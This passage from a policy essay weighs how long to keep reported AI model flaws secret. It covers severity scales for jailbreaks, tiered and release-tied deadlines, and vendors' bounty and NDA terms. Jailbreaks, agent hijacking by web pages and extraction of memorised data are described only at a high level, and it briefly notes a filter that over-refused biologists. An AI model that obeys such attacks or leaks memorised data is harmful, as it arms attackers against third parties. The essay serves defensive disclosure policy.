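A partial report can do more for users by describing what could go wrong and how to guard against it, while leaving out what an attacker would need. If a vendor misses the 120-day deadline and can't reasonably explain why, the Zero Day Initiative publishes a limited advisory with a mitigation. It refuses to keep a flaw quiet just because the vendor doesn't want to fix it, and in such cases it plans to publish a summary of its exchanges with the vendor. Such a summary would work well for flaws that require retraining, since readers could see what the vendor had promised and when.

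HiddenLayer leaves the first advisory to the vendor. The vendor knows its system best and can say which settings are safe, but it also has a reason to make the flaw sound minor.

Leaving out the details is easier for some AI flaws than for others. If certain web pages can hijack an agent, the finder can tell users to disconnect it from their email without revealing the wording of the attack. With a jailbreak, the general idea may be all an attacker needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or a reasonable period. For a jailbreak that works by writing requests in a particular code, even a one-line description would reveal too much. The finder could still say what kind of harmful help the model gave, how reliably it did so and how long the vendor had known.

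Readers of a partial report also have to trust the finder. A security company may exaggerate a flaw to help sell its services, and a vendor can deny a flaw that nobody else can test. The vendor is unlikely to settle the matter by publishing the report, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make such reports public. One remedy is to give the full details to an independent tester, as the US government did when CAISI checked Fable's safeguards, and to publish the tester's conclusion. CERT/CC also posts vendors' statements, including those that disagree with its assessment, so readers can at least compare the two accounts.

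## Deadlines set by severity or by type of fix

A tiered deadline gives some flaws more time than others under a rule the finder sets in advance, so the vendor doesn't have to ask for an extension. People use "tiered" both for rules that sort flaws by how dangerous they are and for rules that sort them by which part of the system has to change.

Anthropic's new policy sets deadlines by severity, giving vendors less time to fix the most severe bugs. CERT/CC considers the type of fix when it allows extra time for "hard changes", as does 0DIN, which sets a limit for applications but none for models.

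The two rules conflict when a dangerous flaw is in the weights. For the model trained on 40,000 patients' records, which the vendor needs 180 days to replace, a rule based on severity sets the shortest deadline, perhaps 30 days, while a rule based on the type of fix sets the longest. Using the invented numbers from earlier, and assuming patients can do nothing to protect themselves, publishing on day 30 leads to about 1,500 units of harm by day 180, compared with 165 if publication waits for the new model.

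A short deadline for dangerous flaws makes sense only if the vendor can meet it. But a finder can set more than one deadline, giving the vendor days to provide users with some protection while keeping the technique secret for months.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking skills. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The suspension of Fable 5 had just shown that vendors and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

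An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
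| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and gives the jailbreak level 0, "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, with 4 as the most critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

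The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic might raise it if the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed flaws. It might also raise the level if no mitigation is likely soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability.

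That last reason makes sense for deciding how worried to be, but it would cause trouble in a disclosure policy. If a finder gave higher levels shorter deadlines, the flaws that take longest to fix would get the least time.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in a widely used logging tool. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak used to find it then would have been severe. If someone used a jailbreak to find it today, the level would be 0, because every scanner already detects it. The severity of a jailbreak can therefore fall during an embargo, for example if a competitor releases a model that will do the same work without a jailbreak.

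Publishing a flaw can raise its severity level. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. The level on the day of the report may therefore understate the danger of publishing. An assessor could score the flaw twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public, to see how much the embargo lowers its severity.

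For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so very few reports are likely to qualify. The promise applies only after someone has confirmed the severity, and it doesn't include a deadline for making users safe. The draft sets no embargo or publication date for any severity level.

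### From a score to a date

Adding dates to Anthropic's levels would be hard, because one axis can favor an earlier date while another favors a later one. Suppose one jailbreak is easy to find but takes great skill to use, and another is obscure but anybody could copy it. If they have the same capability gain and breadth, their totals may be equal. Yet secrecy prevents much more misuse of the obscure one, because publication would give it to people who could never have found it themselves, whereas the other is easily found anyway.

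The earlier formula gives very different publication dates for the two flaws, even with h still at 2 and a at 0.9. If people rediscover the easy flaw ten times as fast as in the original example, and H stays at 10, the best publication date is day 9. If people rediscover the obscure flaw at the original rate, but publishing it would do twice as much harm, so that H is 20, the finder should wait for the fix.

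Deadlines based on severity scores have caused problems in software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US government agencies used it to decide how quickly to repair them. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced CVSS with a method called SSVC for that purpose. A CVSS base score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

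Those deadlines were for repairing systems rather than publishing flaws, but a lack of information about attackers would also be a problem for an embargo. The vendor of a hosted model can find some of that information by searching its logs. A score for the technique alone also leaves out where people use the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

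In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, so at least three of its criteria resemble Anthropic's axes. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing a broader scale that covers poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks.

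### Matching the response to the risk

A week before Anthropic published its draft, Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a severity assessment for the US government to use. Three of its four axes are similar to Anthropic's. "Universality" measures the range of requests a jailbreak works on, "unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting answers are, and "diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

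The fourth axis, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic does not score depth separately. Depth can change quickly. UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days. A flaw could therefore belong in a higher tier a week after it is reported.

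Under Hayum's plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on other vendors' models, grade the risk and authorise public disclosure. Higher risks would bring stronger responses, from patching the jailbreak, to correcting the safeguards more broadly, to restricting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets improve their defences. Hayum, like Anthropic, doesn't specify a number of days for any of these steps.

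The stronger responses are useful when a fix requires retraining. If a model has a dangerous flaw and retraining will take six months, the vendor could restrict access to the model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A severity grade would help the vendor decide how drastic its response should be.

### An illustrative tier table

The following table is an illustration, not any organisation's policy. Days are counted from when the finder reports the flaw. Severity determines when the vendor must have an interim mitigation in place and when the finder publishes a notice giving only the vendor, product and dates. The type of fix mainly determines when the full details come out.

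| Type of flaw | Interim mitigation | Public notice | Full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower severity, fix outside the weights | Day 7 to 30 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Lower severity, fix in the weights | Day 7 to 30 | Day 45 | Day 180 |
| Higher severity, fix outside the weights | By day 7 | Day 14 | Day 45 |
| Higher severity, fix in the weights | By day 7 | Day 14 | When the new model passes testing or the old one is off |

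Seven days is a tight but possible limit for a mitigation. Sangfor and OpenAI have both updated filters faster than that. A vendor that can't build a filter in a week can switch off the affected feature. If the vendor sees in its logs that attackers are using the flaw, the finder should publish the notice at once, whatever the tier.

The 180 days are based on a rough estimate that new data takes six months to reach a public model. For a dangerous flaw in the weights, the table has no final date, because publishing a technique that still works could harm people who can't protect themselves. For less severe flaws, a mistake does less harm, and a fixed date keeps some pressure on the vendor.

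The new model may still have the old flaw, so it has to pass a test for it. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026 and found that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

### Three flaws in the table

Suppose a researcher finds a narrow jailbreak, a phrasing that gets a coding model to write one kind of attack program. Anthropic considers such jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only one thing with them. The vendor can train a classifier to block the phrasing, so its deadline is day 30, and the researcher publishes on day 45. In between, the researcher can check whether rewording the request gets past the classifier. A ninety-day rule would keep the flaw secret for another 45 days with little reason to wait.

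A universal jailbreak that enables a wide range of attacks belongs in a higher tier. The vendor has a week to block it, and the public learns on day 14 that the product has an unfixed flaw. But day 45 may be too early to publish the details. Anthropic had to redesign its safeguards to deal with one universal jailbreak, and a redesign could well take longer than training a classifier. The finder should test variants before day 45 and grant an extension if many of them still work.

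The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats that as a reason for a higher severity score, but it also makes the disclosure date harder to set. One vendor may be able to block the jailbreak with a classifier, while another has released its weights and can't. The finder can publish the technique only once, so they have to base the date on the slowest repair. If that repair will never reach every copy, the finder can publish a partial report without the working prompt.

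Memorised personal data fits these severity scales badly. Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and a model that reveals a stranger's address doesn't make anyone better at hacking. An assessor would have to consider how private the data is, how many people it concerns and whether it is available elsewhere.

The passages that Nasr's team confirmed in ChatGPT were already on the public web, so one could argue that the flaw was of lower severity and needed a fix in the weights. The team told OpenAI on 30 August 2023. Under the table's deadlines, OpenAI would have needed a filter by 29 September, a brief notice would have appeared on 14 October, and the technique would have stayed secret until 26 February 2024. The team actually published everything on 28 November 2023.

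Under these dates, the public would have received a warning earlier and the technique would have stayed secret for another ninety days, but neither change would have made much difference. A notice without technical details would not have warned a hospital against training a model on its patients' records. The extra secrecy would have protected little, because similar prompts were already public.

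The severity would be higher in the example of the unpublished hospital records. No filter works there, so the vendor would have to withdraw the model within a week.

### Who decides how severe a flaw is

Anthropic and the US government would probably have put Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak in different severity tiers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix it (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Anthropic later described every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

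If the new classifier took the full 18 days between the export controls and their removal, Anthropic would have met the table's deadline for a less severe flaw with 12 days to spare, but missed the deadline for a more severe one by 11 days.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that vendors have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Vendors' standards also differ, so a flaw that gets the highest severity grade from one may hardly interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but want each vendor to publish its criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Under their proposal, finders could appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the vendor would publish statistics on how often this happened.

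Resilient Cyber also expects a scale to lack credibility if vendors maintain it for their own models, and suggests having a body such as OWASP maintain it instead. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, but the concern is still reasonable.

Outsiders can already do some of the grading. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's measurements of the cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. These tests measure a model's safeguards as a whole, but a similar test could estimate how much one reported jailbreak lowers an attacker's costs.

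Finders also have reason to exaggerate, since a critical flaw brings more attention than a minor one. If the two sides can't agree on a flaw's severity, the vendor could meet the earlier deadline for an interim mitigation while an independent tester decides. If the tester finds the flaw was minor, users will have put up with some unnecessary refusals. That is usually less harmful than leaving a serious flaw open for another three weeks, though a crude filter can be a real nuisance, as biologists found with Fable 5.

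### When nobody knows what the fix will be

When a flaw is reported, often neither side can tell which part of the system has to change. OpenAI needed several months to find the cause of its model's goblin habit, and Google and its critics still disagree about how deep a fix jailbreaks need.

In the illustrative table, this uncertainty has no effect until day 45, because the earlier dates depend only on severity. A finder could therefore at first treat every flaw as one the vendor can fix without changing the weights. To get the longer period, the vendor would have to explain by day 45 what in the training caused the flaw and why a classifier isn't enough.

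This puts the burden of proof on the vendor, which knows most about the system. But a vendor may believe that its filter is good enough and learn that it isn't only on day 60, when attackers use the published details to get past it. Testing variants before publication makes this less likely, but a finder with little money or computing power may not be able to test many.

### Arguing over the tier

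Silvanovich wants to remove negotiation from Project Zero's disclosures, and tiered deadlines would bring some of it back. A vendor would gain 23 days to build a mitigation by persuading the finder to lower the severity, and 135 days of secrecy by persuading the finder that a less severe flaw is in the weights. Vendors would therefore have more reason to argue about the type of fix, which is harder for outsiders to check than the severity.

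Finer severity grading would cause more disputes over which tier a flaw belongs in. Combining Anthropic's five levels with two types of fix would produce ten tiers, and a one-point difference on a single axis could move a flaw into a different tier. The table has only two severity levels, which treats some very different flaws alike but leaves fewer borderline cases. The finder can also name the tier in the original report and not pause the deadline during a dispute, so that the vendor gains nothing by prolonging it.

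Project Zero may report too many bugs to argue even briefly about each one, but a researcher who reports two or three model flaws a year probably has time to.

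## Deadlines tied to the next model release

If a flaw can be removed only by more training, the vendor's release schedule could set the publication date. The finder would publish when the vendor releases a model without the flaw or at a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. The vendor then wouldn't have to request an extension, and the finder wouldn't have to judge whether the request was honest.

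None of the policies described so far ties its deadline to the next model release, so the rule is best treated as a proposal. 0DIN's rule for model flaws comes closest, since it also waits for a fix, but it has no final deadline. The proposal is attractive mainly because outsiders can see a release but not a training run. Users also have a safer model to switch to when the details are published.

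### Planning around the next retraining

People who run spam and malware filters have planned this way for years. In 2022 AI Village, a group known for its events at the DEF CON hacking conference, commented on a draft guide to AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency. Its comment, *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, recommends two measures for models that face attackers. Time-to-bypass is how long a model lasts before someone gets past it. A longer time-to-bypass makes the model more likely to hold until its next scheduled retraining. Response time is how quickly the vendor reacts to a bypass.

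AI Village said that models that detect malware need retraining about once a month, and those that detect spam perhaps once a week. It wanted NIST to recommend scheduled lifecycles for models and a guaranteed response time for anyone who reports a problem. It complained that Microsoft and OpenAI had taken months even to respond to a warning that Codex, then a code-writing model, was recommending insecure code.

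A useful test of an interim mitigation is how long attackers take to bypass it. A spam filter has to hold for a week, while a filter protecting a flawed language model may have to hold for months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company expected its cybersecurity classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, took five days to adapt one jailbreak strategy to the launch version of those safeguards. Most attackers are less skilled, but a vendor waiting for its next model should still expect to update the filter several times. How quickly the vendor responds to each bypass may therefore matter more than the quality of the first filter.

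### How often new models come out

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 became generally available 84 days later, on 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release 69 days after that, on 9 November.

The company's Opus models seem to come out slightly more often. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, which for all three Fable models is exactly a year after release. If the same is true of Opus models, then Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 came out at intervals of 70, 42, 57 and 60 days.

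OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (TestingCatalog, 2025) and GPT-6 Astra 266 days later, on 3 September 2026. It released at least three models in between (GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6), so the average gap between releases was at most 67 days.

This rule would usually lead to publication within ninety days if every release fixed every flaw reported since the last one, but the next release may come too soon after a report to include the fix.

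### Which release can include the repair

Vendors generally pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then shape its behaviour in a shorter stage called post-training. A vendor can make a new release by repeating only post-training. That might teach the model to refuse a particular jailbreak, but it probably wouldn't remove medical records the model had memorised in pretraining.

A release's name doesn't show which training stages the vendor repeated, and the documentation may not either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes both stages in general terms but doesn't specify whether the company pretrained the model from scratch. Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the next model's training summary and earlier ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so some of its training text was at most three months old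 at release, half the six months that Stanley's colleagues estimated. But a vendor can add recent text to an existing model, so the cutoff doesn't show that Anthropic started from scratch.

Whichever stage needs correcting, a correction has a deadline for getting into the next model. OpenAI missed that deadline with the goblin habit. Suppose a vendor releases a model every G days and needs L days to get a correction into a release, including the time to find the cause, train and test. The correction can go into the next release if that release is at least L days away, and otherwise must go into a later one. The wait from report to corrected release is therefore between L and G + L days, and averages L + G/2 if reports arrive at random times. The table uses a gap of 80 days, close to Fable's, and three invented values of L.

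| Time needed for a correction (L) | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 70 days | 110 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 130 days | 170 days |
| 180 days | 180 days | 220 days | 260 days |

A vendor that needs 90 days would meet an outer date of 180 days if nothing slips, but one that needs 180 days would almost always miss it. The finder can work out G from past releases but has to ask the vendor for L.

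The rule makes little sense for flaws that a vendor can fix without new weights. Anthropic updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. Its new classifier for the Amazon jailbreak was ready by 30 June, 63 days before Fable 5.1 came out, so tying publication to the new model would have added two months of secrecy for little benefit. As with a fixed deadline, the publication date also doesn't depend on how well users can protect themselves.

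### If the vendor postpones the release

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests after concluding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. Under the release-tied rule, a delay like this extends the embargo, but only up to the outer date. The finder publishes on that date even if the corrected model is only a week away.

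A short grace period would cover releases that narrowly miss the deadline. It could last 14 days, as Project Zero's once did, again on condition that the vendor has named a release date within that period. For a longer delay, the finder could publish a partial report on the outer date and withhold the technique if releasing it would put people at serious risk. The vendor would still face some pressure but would have less reason to cut its safety tests short.

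The rule also has to define "release". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a launch that began with businesses so they could deal with vulnerabilities first. On 3 September only a limited set of organisations had the model. OpenAI promised it to ChatGPT's paying customers and to outside developers "in the coming days", and the plan Axios reports doesn't mention free users. A finder who published on launch day would have exposed most customers before they could switch. The embargo should last until everyone with access to the flawed model can use the corrected one, or until the outer date, if that comes first.

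### If the new model still has the flaw

A developer may release a model with a known weakness and leave the retraining for a later release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Before the launch, the company found that the model gave overly specific advice on using illegal drugs when users framed their questions as harm reduction. It had described similar behavior in Opus 4.8. As a temporary measure, Anthropic used the default system prompt to tell Fable 5 to decline questions on topics like doses and drug combinations, while still giving information that could save a life. Training the model to draw this line remained "a priority for future releases".

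Fable 5.1 came out 84 days later with the weakness still there. Without a system prompt, it gave harmful responses to 5.3 percent of test requests across all policy areas, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 5 and 3.1 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.5 percent. The company grades these tests strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical details.

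Anthropic found this weakness itself, so there was no embargo. If an outside researcher had reported it in June and agreed to publish at the next release, the flaw would have become public while it was still in the weights. Tying the deadline to the release of "a model trained without the flaw" avoids that, but someone then has to decide whether the flaw is gone. Training rarely eliminates bad responses, so the finder and vendor should agree on a test and a pass mark at the start. The test should include variants of the attack and be run without the system prompt or classifiers. Anthropic lets developers use its models without its default prompt, so the finder could test without the prompt on release day, but the vendor would have to switch off the classifiers.

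The vendor should also publish a short notice each time a release fails the test. In the drug example, the notice could tell developers to put their own instructions in the system prompt, which would protect their users without revealing anything an attacker could use. Vendors already publish something similar in their system cards. Fable 5's system card disclosed the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak on launch day but left out how it worked.

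A vendor can also resolve a flaw by changing its policy. Fable 5 blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, and most of what Amazon's researchers did was get past that block. Fable 5.1 allows these requests from everyone. The ability is still in the weights, so under a strict reading of the rule the embargo would continue. Letting the finder publish makes more sense, because the vendor has decided the behavior is acceptable.

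### If the old model stays available

A flawed model can remain available for months after a corrected one is released. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, 281 days after the release of Fable 5.1. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. On 23 November 2026, it told developers that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a flawed model could remain available there for longer.

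People who choose the newest model may still get answers from an older one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8 if it is about cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it is about biology. The older models therefore receive many of the requests most likely to be dangerous, so a jailbreak that works on them is still worth keeping secret after Fable is fixed.

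After a fixed model is released, the risk from the old one depends on the attack. If a web page can hijack an agent, the people at risk are those still using the old model, and their number falls as customers switch. But an attacker who wants to use a jailbreak or extract memorised data can choose the old model as long as it is on sale, even if hardly anyone else uses it.

For those attacks, the embargo should continue until the vendor has retired every affected model or covered it with a filter that has passed a test against variants. The outer date would still apply. If filters didn't count, a flaw reported at Fable 5's launch would stay secret for at least a year. A filter is also more realistic than retraining an old model, because Anthropic stops updating models once it classes them as "legacy". The vendor could retire the model early, but requests to it would then fail, breaking any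 product still using it.

Retirement may not be permanent, either. Anthropic keeps the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. It would first need to check them against every technique published since they were retired.

### If the weights are open

Under this rule, the finder of a flaw in an open-weight model, which no vendor can fully repair, publishes on the day when the fewest people have installed the corrected version. The finder could instead wait a fixed time after the release, such as the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installing patches, so that companies hosting the model could switch to the new version. If the flaw is dangerous, the finder should leave the working details out of the report even after the wait.

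### If several vendors share the flaw

When a flaw affects several vendors, the rule doesn't specify whose release counts. Suppose a researcher had reported a jailbreak to Anthropic and OpenAI on 15 June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on day 78 after the report, and OpenAI released Astra on day 80. If OpenAI's fix had been ready for Astra but Anthropic's had missed Fable 5.1, Anthropic's next chance to fix Fable was on day 147. Publishing the jailbreak when Astra came out would have left Fable vulnerable to it for 67 days.

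The finder should therefore wait for the last vendor to finish its fix, but set one outer date for all of them so that a slow vendor can't delay publication indefinitely. A slow vendor still prolongs the secrecy for everyone else. Vendors that finish early need to agree explicitly to keep quiet about the technique until publication, because a vendor normally publishes its system card on release day and may want to describe what it has fixed.

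The finder should also check that the vendors share the flaw. Weaker models, including some from other companies, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and all eight that Anthropic tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. These tests showed that the models had the same skill, but not whether their safeguards had the same flaw. If another vendor already allows the request, it has nothing to fix, and its next release shouldn't affect the publication date.

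## What vendors and researchers have agreed to

A finder can follow any of these rules only if they haven't already promised the vendor something else. People who join a vendor's reward programme accept its terms on publication, and some also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to talk about what they find. Most of these terms let the vendor decide when the finder may publish, and they rarely set a deadline for that decision.

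### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic takes reports of ordinary security bugs through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many companies. In terms dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. It also asks them not to reveal a flaw's details, or even its existence, until they have written confirmation from the company. The terms set no time limit of their own for that confirmation, but they refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to deal with a real flaw promptly "to the extent feasible".

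A finder may have to keep waiting to publish even after Anthropic closes a report. In May, the company was working on a broad fix to how Claude Code, its coding tool, asks permission before running commands. It warned that it would probably close new reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt as duplicates if the fix would cover them. The terms give no date for the fix and don't make clear whether the finder can publish once a report is closed.

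Jailbreaks are outside this programme. Anthropic pays for some of them under the separate terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of dangerous biology questions. The May 2026 terms require participants to sign an NDA and allow them to tell outsiders only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Participants may not disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, without Anthropic's express consent. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

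There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The test questions are sensitive, participants learn how the classifiers work, and a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed in its newest model may still work on an older model or another company's. But the ban would continue after every affected model had been fixed or retired, when most of these reasons would no longer apply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the NDA doesn't make clear whether a participant may warn a second vendor about a jailbreak that also works on that vendor's models. Anthropic's HackerOne terms for ordinary bugs explicitly allow finders to report similar flaws to other companies.

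A third set of terms covers jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking skills. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme to receive them in July 2026, after the US government suspended the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made these terms more open because it was under pressure to show it could handle such reports. They want the same terms for biology.

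They also write that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a dangerous biological jailbreak directly to a developer. This is overstated for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for such reports. The problem may be that there are too many channels. The HackerOne terms give one email address for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives another. With the form, the bounty and the Fable programme, that makes at least five ways to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting channels, or didn't know which one to use for a particular flaw.

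### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that finders had to keep flaws confidential until the company's security team authorised disclosure, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of a report. OpenAI's July 2024 terms still included that aim. Nasr's team also gave OpenAI 90 days in the summer of 2023.

OpenAI's 90-day period was only a target, and it didn't apply to jailbreaks. OpenAI excluded them because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed people to a feedback form instead. But it promised legal protection to researchers who followed its rules when studying such problems.

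In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained how it handles reports of flaws that may qualify for the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It asks finders to keep a flaw secret until it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation" in place, and then works out a publication date with them. The old Linux kernel embargoes started when a fix existed. OpenAI would also accept a mitigation as the starting point, so a flaw that needed retraining would not have to stay secret until the new model was ready. The policy excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so outsiders can't use the list to see how quickly it repairs its hosted products.

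In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time. The program again excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other kinds of flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finder is therefore less likely to be paid, or to have any agreed terms, if the flaw is hard to repair.

Biology is the exception. The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but still requires participants to sign an NDA.

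| Programme and date of terms | Jailbreaks covered | NDA | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, HackerOne, May 2026 | None | No | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model-safety bounty, May 2026 | Universal, biology | Yes | Only with express consent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme, July 2026 | Hacking | No | After coordinating the timing |
| OpenAI, security bounty, July 2024 | None | No | After authorisation, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
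| OpenAI, CVE policy, November 2025 | None | No | On an agreed date after a fix or mitigation |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal, biology | Yes | No date given |

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its AI reward programme, as SecurityWeek reported. Piao and colleagues quote two reasons from Google's policy. The first is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true when someone gets a chatbot to swear at them, but if the model explains how to make a weapon, the danger is to other people. The second is that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", though that needn't stop a vendor from blocking a particular one.

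Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, also exclude jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's bounty terms direct reports of model problems to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

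A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its programme gives up the chance to agree on an embargo with the finder. The finder has made no promise under the programme and can choose when to publish, as Ahmed and colleagues did. But the finder may also face legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks many vendors' usage rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a programme's promise not to sue may not cover research that the programme excludes.

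They suspect that fear of lawsuits also makes some vendors reluctant to answer. Legal scholars have pointed out that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. Each missed repair deadline would add to that record, so the same fear may help explain why vendors avoid naming dates.

### Permission without a date

Under an extendable deadline, a vendor that wants more time has to ask the finder, who can refuse. Most of the terms in the table instead require the finder to get the vendor's permission to publish, which the vendor can withhold by refusing or not replying. Unless the terms set a date on which silence counts as consent, the embargo has no deadline.

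In the earlier example, the bluffing vendor repairs nothing until the finder publishes. If users can avoid half of the harm after a warning, publishing on day 90 leads to 200 units of harm. If the finder instead waits for permission that never comes, the harm passes 200 units on about day 203 and reaches about 486 by the end of a year, with the flaw still unrepaired.

If the vendor is honest, the open-ended embargo does no harm in this example, because waiting for the fix was the best choice anyway. But a disclosure deadline would also do that vendor little harm if the finder was willing to extend it.

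Setting a deadline could put the finder's legal protection at risk. Anthropic promises not to take legal action only if a report is "unconditional" and free of threats, and OpenAI's 2024 terms forbid tactics meant "to elicit a response under duress". A note saying that the finder will publish on day 90 is meant to pressure the vendor. But these clauses are probably aimed at people who demand money, and Anthropic asks finders in its 2025 policy to mention any plans to publish. Anthropic would therefore probably accept a stated date, but publishing on that date without written confirmation would break its terms.

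A vendor could solve most of this problem by adding one sentence to its disclosure policy. For ordinary bugs, it could treat permission to publish as granted after a set number of days unless it has replied with a reason for the delay and a new date. For dangerous jailbreaks, it could let the finder publish only a brief notice or a partial report from that date.

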